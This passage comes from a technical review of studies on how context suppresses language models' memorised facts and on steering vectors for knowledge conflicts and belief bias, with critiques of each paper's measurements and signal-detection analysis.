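They interpret these cosines as meaning that the vectors are nearly at right angles, but so are almost any two vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosines of random pairs cluster around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, shown in the last column, where d is the number of dimensions. The observed averages are all negative, with magnitudes roughly four to nine times that standard deviation. The comparison is rough because activations aren't random vectors, but it suggests that the context consistently pushes against the right answer.

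A small negative cosine can also have a large effect. Ignoring the rescaling, the change in a logit is the product of the interference vector's length, the answer vector's length and the cosine between them. With lengths of 100 and 1 and a cosine of −0.1, the logit falls by 10, which is easily enough to reverse an answer. Even if the context completely suppressed the right answer, the cosine would not be near −1. For example, if the context removed a component of size 3 that supported the right answer and added unrelated components with a combined size of 30, the cosine would be about −0.1.

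Zhang and Lin also found that the cosine closely tracked the fall in the right answer's logit, explaining 90% of the variation in Qwen and 87% in GLM. This follows largely from the same formula, so it is little evidence about the mechanism. In their measurements, the right answer's logit fell sharply in all three models, mostly in the last fifth of the layers, which means the right answer is suppressed at the output, whatever happens in earlier layers.

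The study cannot establish what happens earlier, because the researchers only observed the activations and did not intervene on them. They also kept only the cases in which the model complied, so they could not check whether the same pattern appears when it resists. The pattern may therefore occur whenever a model reads a false claim. Because the questions are multiple choice, the right answer's vector probably represents a letter such as "B" rather than the fact itself.

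### Does the model still recall the fact?

A prompt cannot change a model's weights, so a memorized fact remains stored in them. It is harder to tell whether the model still retrieves that fact when it answers from the context. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) provides causal evidence that the context can reduce this retrieval.

One study used models that accept both text and images. Each prompt gave a false statement about a person, building or artwork, then asked a question identifying the subject by name or with a picture. The models tended to give the memorised answer more often when shown a picture. In the most extreme case, Gemma-3-12B gave a building's true country 2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83% of the time when it showed a picture.

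In the early and middle layers, feed-forward steps at the position of a name normally retrieve facts about it. When the researchers stopped the name's tokens from attending to the false statement, the memorised answer became much more likely. Most of this shift disappeared when they repeated the block but restored the feed-forward outputs from the normal run. The context had therefore acted largely by changing those outputs, rather than by supplying the false answer directly through attention.

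Removing those layers' output in the normal run had little effect on named entities but made the memorised answer much less likely for pictures. This fits the researchers' explanation that the false statement suppresses recall for names, but the model recognises pictures too late for it to do so. Inserting a picture's later-layer representation at the first layer lowered the rate of memorised answers to near the rate for names. The researchers tested the mechanism in three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and mainly on the kinds of fact with the largest gaps, so it may be weaker elsewhere.

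The order of the prompt probably matters too. A transformer processes text from left to right, so a false statement can only suppress recall at a name that comes after it. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested models on medical questions followed by a hint that a person with a certain level of training favoured a wrong option. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B normally answered correctly, accuracy fell to 15% when the hint came from a board-certified physician. Hints from a first-year student lowered accuracy much less.

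Joswin and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read information from activations, to identify the correct option from the last token of prompts without hints. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions where the physician's hint changed the answer, the probes' accuracy dropped from above 90% to about 5% after a late layer. They call this erasure of knowledge. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the probes were mostly reading the hinted option. In ordinary prompts the correct option is usually the one the model is about to choose, so the probes may have learned to read that choice. Only a probe trained on prompts with hints could show whether the correct option was still readable in some other form.

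One of the paper's own examples suggests that some of the knowledge remained. Asked to reason step by step about a diabetic patient, Gemma-2-9B derived the right urine values, including low bicarbonate, both with and without the hint. With the hint, it then chose an option that listed high bicarbonate.

The effect of stated expertise is disputed. Based on activation-swapping experiments, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that users' opinions suppress learned knowledge in later layers, but that claimed expertise makes no difference. Joswin and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments placed the opinion before the question.

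A general truth probe would still have this problem. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. It reversed after an "opposite day" prompt with a few examples. They then fitted a second direction that did not reverse under that prompt. It still reversed for questions on the topic of a role-play conversation, but changed little for unrelated facts. A probe that labels a false claim as true may therefore be tracking the role the model is playing.

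Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models recognise the falsehoods they repeat. In 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the attention heads that responded most to false statements also responded most when a user stated a false belief. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised how often it agreed with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads evidently help the model resist false claims. But Pandey identified them by their average response across all the prompts, and the unedited Gemma-2-2B resisted the false belief in most of those. The average signal could come mainly from these cases, so it does not establish that the model recognised the error when it agreed.

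*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) tests this more directly by removing the false answer's direction from Minerva-7B, an Italian model. On 25 facts, the model accepted 18 falsehoods when the prompt took them for granted while asking about something else, but only one to four when the prompt asserted them and then asked for the truth. The researchers selected 25 replies in which the model had repeated a falsehood although the true answer was still visible in its middle layers. Removing the false answer's direction from the later layers restored the true answer in 11 of them. Removing a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the true answer's direction restored it in none.

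They also trained a probe that distinguished true from false with 77% accuracy. Removing its direction restored no answers, so here too the information was readable but had no apparent influence. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, similarly found that the features most closely aligned with a truth probe are not necessarily the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

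In those 11 cases, the true answer ranked close enough behind the false one that the model gave it once the false one was removed. The test started with replies that already contained a trace of the true answer, so it can't show how often memorised facts survive in general. Li and colleagues' head edits restored most memorised answers in Llama-3-8B even when the prompt contained a false paragraph, which shows that the fact is often recoverable. But those edits may have restarted a retrieval that the context had suppressed, so they don't show that the unedited model had recalled the fact.

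## How do the methods compare, and how far do their gains carry?

Researchers measured most of the gains described so far by testing their own methods with their own prompts and scoring. Lou and colleagues compared eight earlier methods and their new steering vector on the same questions, using four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then tested the vector on tasks that involve more than choosing between two answers.

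### The same questions for every method

The new vector uses the basic method of activation steering. The researchers kept questions that a model answered correctly in five phrasings without a passage, but answered falsely when it read a false passage. They subtracted the model's average activation with the passage from its average without it, at the last token of the prompt. They chose the layer where the two averages differed most in direction, and added the vector only at that layer and token. Adding a positive multiple of the vector pushes the model towards memory, and adding a negative multiple pushes it towards the context.

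The table gives results on NQ-Swap for the new vector and seven of the earlier methods. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of replies that gave only the passage's answer when the method favoured the context. The second is the percentage that gave only the memorised answer when the method favoured memory.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
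| No intervention | 49.4 / 33.7 | 36.7 / 46.5 | 52.6 / 32.8 | 45.8 / 42.2 |
| ContextFocus | 56.8 / 44.6 | 42.3 / 49.1 | 58.1 / 45.2 | 51.2 / 47.7 |
| Minder and colleagues' direction | 52.3 / 53.5 | 46.1 / 50.8 | 60.7 / 58.6 | 54.6 / 52.1 |
| CSKS | 57.2 / 52.4 | 49.7 / 51.7 | 62.9 / 66.3 | 56.8 / 54.3 |
| CK-PLUG | 53.4 / 54.5 | 55.2 / 52.9 | 64.3 / 74.7 | 57.7 / 56.2 |
| PH3 | 52.4 / 48.3 | 51.5 / 47.8 | 54.3 / 61.5 | 49.1 / 49.5 |
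| JuICE | 54.5 / 53.4 | 48.4 / 53.3 | 66.9 / 78.4 | 58.3 / 57.1 |
| SpARE | 52.7 / 58.7 | 54.4 / 49.2 | 68.3 / 77.3 | 55.9 / 55.4 |
| Lou and colleagues' vector | 55.5 / 56.8 | 56.0 / 54.6 | 65.4 / 80.9 | 60.2 / 59.0 |

These methods raised the Llama model's context-following rate from 49.4% to between 52.3% and 57.2%, and its rate of memorised answers from 33.7% to as much as 58.7%. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were larger towards the context. In general, the methods produced larger gains for whichever answer the unedited model gave less often, so the starting rates explain part of the difference.

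The new vector has the highest score in five of the eight comparisons in the paper's table, SpARE in two and CSKS in one. The table misleadingly bolds the new vector's 55.5% on Llama as the best result, although ContextFocus and CSKS both score higher. It also swaps the citations for PH3 and JuICE.

Some of these gains are much smaller than the methods' developers reported. ContextFocus raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on NQ-Swap from 55.5% to 75.4% in its developers' tests, but by only 7.4 points here. Scoring probably accounts for some of the gap. Lou and colleagues gave no credit for a reply that mentioned both the passage's answer and the memorized one, so a method can gain by making a model drop its objections. In one example, Qwen3-8B first dated the original Harry Potter book to 1997. With some steering, it gave the passage's date, 11 November 1918, but added that the correct date was 1997.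 With more steering, it gave only the passage's date.

Small differences between the methods also mean little, because the results depend heavily on details of the set-up. Lou and colleagues normally added their vector after a layer's feed-forward step. Adding it between the attention and feed-forward steps instead raised Mistral-7B's context-following rate from 60.2% to 71.1%, higher than any method in the table. But when they steered Gemma-2-9B towards memory, the same change cut the rate from 80.9% to 33.8%.

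Better evidence in the prompt helped the Llama model more than any of the interventions did. At the highest of four levels of contextual evidence, the model followed the context 73.5% of the time without steering, and steering added only 1.3 points. With steering towards the context, the model followed it on 56.2% of easy questions, 57.3% of medium ones and 74.3% of hard ones. All three figures are above the 55.5% reported for the whole set, so they cannot all come from the same questions and settings as that overall result.

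### Two other comparisons

An earlier comparison by researchers who had not developed most of the methods was also discouraging. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven techniques, including PH3, COIECD, prompting and fine-tuning, on up to 11 models. The models read passages that were correct, contradicted their memory, or were irrelevant. The benchmark rewards following the first two kinds and answering from memory when the passage is irrelevant.

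Prompting, fine-tuning and PH3 brought every model that was not already perfect to nearly 100% on one-sentence false statements from CounterFact. They had no comparable success on altered passages from Natural Questions or on DRUID, a fact-checking dataset in which the model judges whether real web evidence supports a claim. PH3 made models follow conflicting passages more often but also made them more likely to be misled by irrelevant ones. The techniques' average net gain across all three kinds of passage was close to zero on Natural Questions and DRUID. Prompting was among the most stable techniques, with no sharp drop on any kind of passage.

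*TASK Memory* retests Lou and colleagues' vector with a score that also penalises using a note where it does not apply. Models read a note with a changed fact, then answered questions about that fact and about similar entities the note did not cover. The score combines how often they adopted the note where it applied with how often they kept a correct answer where it did not. Across five models and two datasets, the published differences imply that the vector changed the score by −0.7 to +1.7 points compared with the note alone. Context-aware decoding (CAD) lowered the score in all ten cases, by 1.5 to 25 points.

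This rerun also has a weakness, because the researchers were promoting a rival method and tuned the strength of each older method on Qwen3-8B, then used the same setting on the other four models. Even so, a vector that only helps a model copy from relevant passages should have raised the score more than it did.

### "Context is present" or "prefer the context"?

Lou and colleagues' vector, like the one in ContextFocus, may represent little more than the presence of a passage. To check, they built two control vectors in the same way, using passages that didn't support a rival answer. For one, they compared no passage with the unaltered passage, which agrees with the model's memory. For the other, they compared no passage with a passage from a different question.

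The results below are laid out as before, with steering towards the context first and towards memory second. Each column heading names the kind of passage the researchers used to build the vector.

| Test set | No steering | Conflicting | Agreeing | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 81.7 / 15.9 | 96.5 / 86.5 | 84.4 / 72.6 | 83.2 / 74.0 |
| MacNoise | 27.4 / 46.2 | 44.5 / 73.5 | 31.2 / 67.1 | 34.0 / 62.1 |
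| MemoTrap | 29.7 / 67.1 | 57.0 / 84.1 | 49.9 / 71.7 | 47.5 / 75.3 |
| CounterFact | 60.8 / 36.0 | 64.1 / 54.4 | 57.6 / 46.1 | 55.1 / 49.1 |

When the goal was to make the model answer from memory, the control vectors achieved between 55% and 82% of the conflict vector's effect on every set except MemoTrap. This makes sense if the vectors mostly represent the presence of a passage. Removing that signal would leave the model to answer as if it had only the question, and it would matter little which passage the researchers had used to find the signal.

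For steering towards the context, by contrast, the controls achieved at most 39% of the effect on ParaConflict and MacNoise, and on CounterFact they made the model follow the context less often. When the prompt already contains a passage, strengthening the signal that it is present evidently does little. MemoTrap was again the exception, with the controls achieving 65% and 74% of the effect. Its prompts contain an instruction about how a phrase should end, so a general push to use the earlier text may be enough.

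The three vectors point in similar directions. On NQ-Swap, the conflict vector has a cosine of 0.899 with the vector from agreeing passages and 0.879 with the one from irrelevant passages. These two control vectors have a cosine of 0.875 with each other. The vectors are similar partly because all three start from the same average without a passage.

A cosine of 0.9 also leaves room for a real difference. If v is the conflict vector and c its cosine with a control, then v has a part of length c · ‖v‖ along the control and a part of length

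√(1 − c²) · ‖v‖

at right angles to it. With c = 0.899, the second part is 0.44 times as long as the whole vector. That is long enough to explain why the conflict vector works better than the controls, although the cosine alone cannot establish what this part represents. It could be a preference for the passage, a sign that the passage contradicts memory, or just preparation to copy an unexpected word. Steering with the difference between altered and unaltered passages would be a cleaner test, because the presence, length and topic of the passage would largely cancel out.

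Steering a model to use whatever text is in its prompt should also make it use text that does not apply. *TASK Memory* tests this with a different vector, one that always favours the note in the prompt. On questions about other entities, Qwen3-8B wrongly gave the note's answer 39.2% of the time without steering and 43.5% with it. On rephrased questions about the right entity, the model followed the note 88.2% of the time with or without steering. The paper's own method, which chooses between two vectors for each question, raised the rate on rephrased questions to 96.7% and cut wrong use of the note on other entities to 7.5%.

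### The cost when nothing conflicts

Lou and colleagues also steered models on questions without a conflicting passage. They had kept only questions that the model answered correctly, so accuracy without steering was 100%. Steering towards the context lowered it to 85.5% on ParaConflict, 86.7% on MacNoise, 91.1% on MemoTrap and 91.7% on CounterFact.

Accuracy started at 100%, so any disturbance could only lower it, and some of the loss may not come from a preference for context. Steering towards memory also lowered accuracy, to 80.8% on MacNoise and 84.2% on MemoTrap, even though the model could already answer these questions from memory. The vector therefore seems to damage recall as well as change which source the model prefers.

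Stronger steering also reduced the number of replies that the researchers counted as valid. On MacNoise, Llama-3.1-8B gave 1,047 valid replies without steering, 706 at the strength they chose for following the context, and 147 at the next strength up.

These losses affect the main results if the accompanying percentages are shares of the valid replies, as their layout suggests. On MacNoise, the rise from 27.3% to 43.8% would then mean about 23 more replies that give the context's answer. On ParaConflict, the rate rose from 81.8% to 98.8%, but the number of such replies would have fallen from about 1,400 to 1,276. On MemoTrap, the number would still have risen, from 188 to about 331.

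### From factual conflicts to longer tasks

The vector derived from NQ-Swap works on other factual conflicts without retuning, but the gains vary by model and dataset. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's context-following rate by 23.3 points on MemoTrap but only 0.7 on CounterFact, and Gemma-2-9B's by 4.0 points on MemoTrap and 25.2 on CounterFact. The authority direction hardly transferred from colours to materials, but those experiments swapped in values of the size that occurs naturally in the model, whereas Lou and colleagues could choose a much stronger intervention.

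They then used the same vector on seven tasks in which the prompt supplies documents, an earlier conversation or a set of rules. Each cell gives the scores without and with steering.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (false documents) | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 81.0 → 86.0 |
| CRAG (web documents) | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 27.3 → 28.5 |
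| LoCoMo (conversations) | 8.5 → 13.2 | 9.8 → 13.1 | 8.8 → 10.5 | 9.4 → 10.7 |
| LoCoMo-Plus (conversations) | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 | 9.2 → 17.2 | 32.7 → 35.9 |
| LongMemEval (conversations) | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 44.2 | 40.2 → 41.6 |
| IFEval (rules) | 33.6 → 35.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 | 29.2 → 30.5 | 25.1 → 29.4 |
| FollowBench (rules) | 14.5 → 14.9 | 15.7 → 18.3 | 16.1 → 17.0 | 14.9 → 15.9 |

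The gains on RGB are large, but the task is similar to those used to derive the vector. Its 100 questions come with documents that support a false answer, and a reply earns credit for giving that answer, so a model can score well by repeating the documents. For example, a reply is marked correct if it says that Marine Le Pen won the 2017 French presidential election.

CRAG is a better test of ordinary use because its web passages may be out of date, noisy or only partly relevant. The vector raised scores there by 1.1 to 2.5 points, or roughly 6 to 13 more correct answers in a sample of 500 questions. Most gains on conversations and rules were also below five points.

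The large exception is Qwen3-8B's 17.2-point gain on LoCoMo-Plus, where a good reply connects a new message to something the user said earlier. In the paper's examples, the original replies gave a generic lesson or reassurance, while the steered replies mention details such as identity theft or a mother's missed cancer diagnosis. The model had no memorised fact to override in these cases, so the gain seems better explained by a general push to refer back to the prompt than by a preference for one of two rival facts.

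The examples of corrected errors on all seven tasks use positive multiples of the vector, even though the paper defines positive multiples as favouring memory. In one, a multiple of +2 changed the answer from Emmanuel Macron to Marine Le Pen, which matched the false documents rather than memory. The simplest explanation is that the researchers reversed the sign for these tasks, but until they confirm it, the results are weaker evidence about what the vector represents.

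### Programming with an invented rule

Code generation makes it harder to satisfy a premise by copying it. If a prompt states that a Python function no longer exists, the model has to solve the problem another way. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) tested this with three Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They picked a function or operator from the model's own solution to a programming problem, then told the model that it had been removed from the language or replaced by a function with a new name. These changes were invented, but real updates to programming libraries create the same kind of conflict.

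All three models mostly kept using the old function. When they did avoid it, their replies were less likely to be correct if the prompt named a replacement than if it only announced the removal. This is surprising because the replacement worked identically, so the model only had to change a name.

To steer the models, the researchers took the average difference in activations between prompts with and without the false rule. They kept only the part along the direction of a probe trained to predict whether a reply would follow the prompt or memory. Of the replies that did not already use the false rule, steering towards it switched 5.7% to 23.9%, depending on the model and problem set.

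A vector derived from questions about capitals and Olympic winners transferred only weakly to code. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it switched 9.2% of replies when steering towards the prompt's rule and 25.0% when steering towards memory, for an overall success rate of 12.6%. The paper's abstract describes the 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but in the results it is the success rate itself.

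Even these low rates may overstate how well the models used the premise. When the prompt said a function had been removed, any reply that left it out counted as following the prompt, even if the code didn't work. Bae and colleagues tested the unsteered programs but did not report how many of the steered ones were correct.

### Conflicts between passages

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 5,781 examples in which the prompt contains several conflicting pieces of evidence. In some, the model must choose between true and false claims, or between facts that held at different times. In others, it must follow separate chains of reasoning and notice that their conclusions conflict.

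The models they tested relied too heavily on the first piece of evidence. In summaries about different people or things with the same name, it accounted for 69% of the measured influence on Llama-3.1-8B's output. To counter this, the researchers first ran the model on each piece of evidence alone and averaged the activations to get a neutral centre, μ. They then recorded the activation with all the evidence together, c. The steering vector at each layer is the average difference, scaled to length 1:

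u = (μ − c) / ‖μ − c‖

During generation they added u at every token. They also compared it with a general vector that increases reliance on context. These are the accuracy percentages on the three reasoning tasks:

| Model | Task | No steering | General context vector | Rebalancing vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chains of reasoning | 24.8 | 34.2 | 37.0 |
| | False claims | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
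| | Changes over time | 19.5 | 34.7 | 38.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Chains of reasoning | 35.7 | 42.1 | 45.7 |
| | False claims | 51.8 | 52.6 | 56.0 |
| | Changes over time | 63.2 | 65.5 | 64.1 |

Steering improved accuracy here on tasks that can require combining evidence, which the capitals prompts could not show. But with the Llama model, the general context vector achieved more than half of the gain on every task, so correcting the preference for the first passage was probably not the main cause. The rebalancing vector could also reflect other differences, because prompts with one piece of evidence are shorter and usually contain no contradiction.

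Higher accuracy on the chains of reasoning could also come from a model answering "uncertain" more often. Some of these questions ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain, and "uncertain" is correct when the evidence leads to conflicting conclusions. The model could therefore score higher on them without reasoning any better.

The rebalancing vector made the written reasoning slightly less faithful. The share of its claims that the evidence supported fell by 1.3 to 4.7 points across the six rows. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to reasoning that combines several pieces of evidence and so goes beyond what any one of them states. Steering could equally have introduced more unsupported claims, and the score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

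### Multi-step questions with false premises

The most direct test gives the model a false premise and asks for something that follows from it. Unedited models can fail this test even when their logic is sound. *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge* (2024) replaced the correct answer in a supporting text with a wrong one, which changed the conclusion. Whenever the model still gave the original answer, its written reasoning had brought in the true fact from memory and reasoned correctly from it. Lou and colleagues edit the activations only at the last token of the prompt, but the memorised fact can return later, during the reasoning.

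A suitable benchmark needs chains in which each false answer feeds into the next question. *CRiT-QA* (2026) builds these chains from MuSiQue by replacing the facts and updating the later steps to match, and it adds misleading distractors. For the question about the river in Poland's capital, the chain would add a false fact about London's river. This is harder than the ContextFocus question about Batman, where the passage stated the final answer.

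*TASK Memory* reports steering results on a similar set, MQuAKE. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a note with each changed fact, which the model had to combine with facts from its own memory. With the notes alone, it answered 69.0% of 600 questions correctly. Adding the vector that makes the model adopt a note raised this to 69.3%, or about two more questions, while adding the pair of vectors lowered it to 62.2%. The pair lowered accuracy because the questions did not name the intermediate entity, so the method treated some necessary notes as irrelevant and steered the model to ignore them.

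The same kind of steering had raised adoption by 8.5 points on single facts. It probably didn't help on multi-step questions because the researchers trained each vector to make the model produce the note's own answer, such as "London", which is only an intermediate result in those questions. A temporary edit to the model's weights did help, raising the score with the notes from 69.0% to 76.8%. The edit made the false fact part of what the model recalled, so the model could use it in later steps like its other knowledge.

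## Do the interventions reduce belief bias or only shift the model's answers?

If an intervention makes a model answer "valid" more often regardless of the argument, the model will accept more valid arguments with false conclusions, like the one about walking whales, but also more invalid arguments. The gap in acceptance rates between believable and unbelievable conclusions can then shrink without the model getting any better at logic. To tell whether an intervention reduces belief bias in a useful sense, researchers have to measure how well the model separates valid from invalid arguments (discrimination) separately from its overall tendency to answer "valid" (response bias).

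### Two numbers instead of one

Signal detection theory provides the standard way to do this. It assumes that every argument strikes the judge as more or less strong, and that the judge accepts those above some threshold. The strengths of valid and of invalid arguments form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, measures discrimination and goes by the name d′. If H is the share of valid arguments that the judge accepts and F the share of invalid ones, then

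d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Response bias depends on the average of the same two values:

lean = ½ · [ z(H) + z(F) ]

A positive lean means that the judge is inclined to say "valid". (Textbooks usually reverse the sign and call the result the criterion, c.)

A hypothetical model accepts 60% of valid arguments and 15% of invalid ones when the conclusion is unbelievable. When the conclusion is believable, it is one standard unit more inclined to say "valid". An intervention makes it half a unit more inclined to say "valid" when the conclusion is unbelievable.

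| Arguments | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 89% | 49% | 70% | 1.29 |
| Unbelievable, before | 60% | 15% | 72% | 1.29 |
| Unbelievable, after | 77% | 30% | 74% | 1.29 |

The difference in average acceptance between believable and unbelievable arguments falls from 32 points to 16, and accuracy rises slightly, but discrimination between valid and invalid arguments is unchanged. Correct acceptances rise by 17 points and false acceptances by 15.

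A steering vector added to every prompt would also raise the model's acceptance of believable arguments. It can still shrink the difference in acceptance between believable and unbelievable arguments, because acceptance cannot go above 100%. A shift of two units for all arguments would cut the difference to 8 points, but the model would accept 83% of the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and 98% of those with believable ones.

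### The dispute about human reasoners

Psychologists argued for years about whether belief changes how well people discriminate valid from invalid arguments or how readily they say "valid". Most theories held that people discriminate better when a conclusion is unbelievable, perhaps because they scrutinise it more. Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged this in 2010. *The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) reproduces the results of one of their experiments, in which people accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and 68% and 32% with unbelievable ones. People seem to discriminate better in the unbelievable case if we compare the gaps between these percentages (36 points against 25). The difference in d′ is small (0.94 against 0.80), and an analysis that also used people's confidence ratings found no difference in discrimination, only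 in readiness to say "valid".

In another experiment, Rotello and Heit used abstract arguments, whose content was neither believable nor unbelievable. They told one group that 85% of the arguments were valid and another group that 15% were, although both groups saw the same arguments. They then treated the first group's answers as if the arguments were believable and the second group's as if they were unbelievable. By the usual scoring, accuracy was 74% where the supposed belief agreed with logic and 44% where it conflicted. Expectations about how many arguments were valid had produced the pattern of belief bias without any beliefs about the content.

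A little algebra explains why. Let the subscript B stand for believable and U for unbelievable arguments, with equal numbers of each kind. Accuracy where belief and logic agree, minus accuracy where they conflict, comes to

½ · [ (H_B + F_B) − (H_U + F_U) ]

This is just the difference in how often the judge says "valid" to the two kinds of conclusion. It contains no information about discrimination.

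Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that a believable conclusion might instead make both valid and invalid arguments seem stronger. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, point out that in the standard model this would have the same effect on the answers as a lower threshold. They therefore gave believable and unbelievable arguments to separate groups, so that each group could set a threshold suited to the arguments it saw. If believability made arguments seem stronger, the groups should have adjusted their thresholds and the bias should have disappeared. But the bias was as large as when the same people saw both kinds, which supports an effect on the threshold.

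Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, combined 22 studies with 993 participants. Believability did not generally affect how well people distinguished valid from invalid arguments, though it did for some people, depending on their reasoning ability. They also concluded that the simple d′ formula is an adequate measure of this ability when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", without confidence ratings.

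The same method seems to work reasonably well for language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that its central assumption, that a push towards one answer shifts the criterion without changing discrimination, held approximately. *Beyond Belief* (2026) used both measures to assess ways of making models less susceptible to misinformation, most of which changed response bias more than discrimination. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, three of them moved the criterion by 0.28 to 0.33 but changed discrimination by less than 0.005, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

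### Steering eight models on syllogisms

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the first experiments on steering against belief bias. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms by filling standard argument forms with words from WordNet, a database that records, for example, that apples are a kind of fruit. They varied validity and plausibility independently, so the set includes valid arguments with absurd conclusions ("Some apples are institutions") and invalid arguments with sensible conclusions.

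The steering vector follows the usual recipe. The researchers ran each model on 2,400 training arguments, then subtracted the average activation on those it misjudged from the average on those it judged correctly. They added a multiple α of this vector at the last token of the prompt, about three quarters of the way through the network, where they had found that information about validity and plausibility was easiest to read. The results on eight models, before and after steering with the best value of α, were:

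| Model | Accuracy (%) | Content effect | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.17 → 73.56 | 44.04 → 6.35 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.79 | 17.50 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.27 → 85.10 | 30.77 → 14.04 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.27 → 74.13 | 32.43 → 20.83 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.00 → 83.27 | 8.46 → 1.92 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75.67 → 77.79 | 14.42 → 12.88 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.29 | 7.12 | 0 |
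| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.85 → 89.90 | 5.39 → 0.96 | −1.5 |

The measure of content effect mixes belief bias with response bias, so these large reductions may not be entirely reductions in belief bias. It averages the difference in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments with the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. The second difference will be large for any model that tends to give the same answer, whatever the reason.

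A model that ignores content completely can have the same content effect as one whose answers depend only on belief bias. A model that answers "valid" to everything is right about half of the plausible arguments and half of the implausible ones, so the first quantity is 0. The second is 100 because the model gets every valid argument right and every invalid one wrong, so its content effect is 50. A model that answers "valid" when the conclusion is plausible and "invalid" otherwise also gets half of each group right. Within each group, its accuracy on valid and invalid arguments differs by 100, so its content effect is also 50 (ignoring the direction of the differences).

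Response bias alone could account for the result for Llama 3.2 1B. A hypothetical model that ignores plausibility and accepts 18% of valid arguments and 2% of invalid ones has an accuracy of 58% and a content effect of 40. If it shifts towards answering "valid" until it makes both kinds of error equally often, with its d′ still at 1.14, it accepts about 72% of valid arguments and 28% of invalid ones. Its accuracy rises to 72% and its content effect falls to 0. Both changes are close to what Valentino and colleagues measured. They do not publish acceptance rates for the four kinds of argument, so readers cannot check how much of the measured change came from response bias.

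### The sign of the vector

The vector points from wrong judgements towards right ones, but its main effect is to change which answer the model tends to give. Valentino and colleagues found that negative values of α generally raised accuracy on valid arguments and positive values raised it on invalid ones, so the best sign depends on which answer the model had been giving too often. In Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B, subtracting the vector worked best, although adding it should have helped if it represented good reasoning.

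The sign of the best α could also change within one model. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the best α from −1.5 to +0.9 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from +0.3 to −1.2 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

Models also favour one answer when there is no content to mislead them. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports how six models judged syllogisms with letters in place of words. Qwen-2.5-7B recognised 72% of the valid arguments and 95% of the invalid ones, so it answered "valid" too rarely. This fits the negative α that suited it in the steering experiments. Mistral-7B had the opposite tendency, recognising every valid argument but only about 71% of the invalid ones.

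Gemma 2 9B may have become slightly worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones after steering. On a test set with equal numbers of each, a model whose ability to tell them apart (d′) is fixed is most accurate when it makes both kinds of error equally often. Steering brought Gemma closer to that balance, so its accuracy should have risen if d′ had stayed the same, but it fell by 1.7 points. Under the standard signal detection model, the scores imply that d′ dropped from at least 2.07 to about 1.93.

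The researchers tried values of α between −3 and 3 on the test set and reported the best for each model. They mention no separate validation data, so they probably used the test answers to choose α. This can hardly explain a 15-point gain in accuracy, but it matters for small gains. They were maximising accuracy divided by content effect, and because α = 0 was among the options, no model could score worse on that ratio than without the intervention.

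That ratio is also a poor guide to quality. It grows without limit as the content effect approaches zero, so it improved by 468% for Qwen 2.5 7B although accuracy rose by only one point. With worked examples in the prompt, steering cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 40.58% to 30.67%, both worse than guessing, but the ratio still improved because the content effect fell too. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that the ranking score in the SemEval competition on the same problem was so sensitive that, on a small sample, it could overly penalise systems with high accuracy and little bias.

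### Letting a classifier choose the direction

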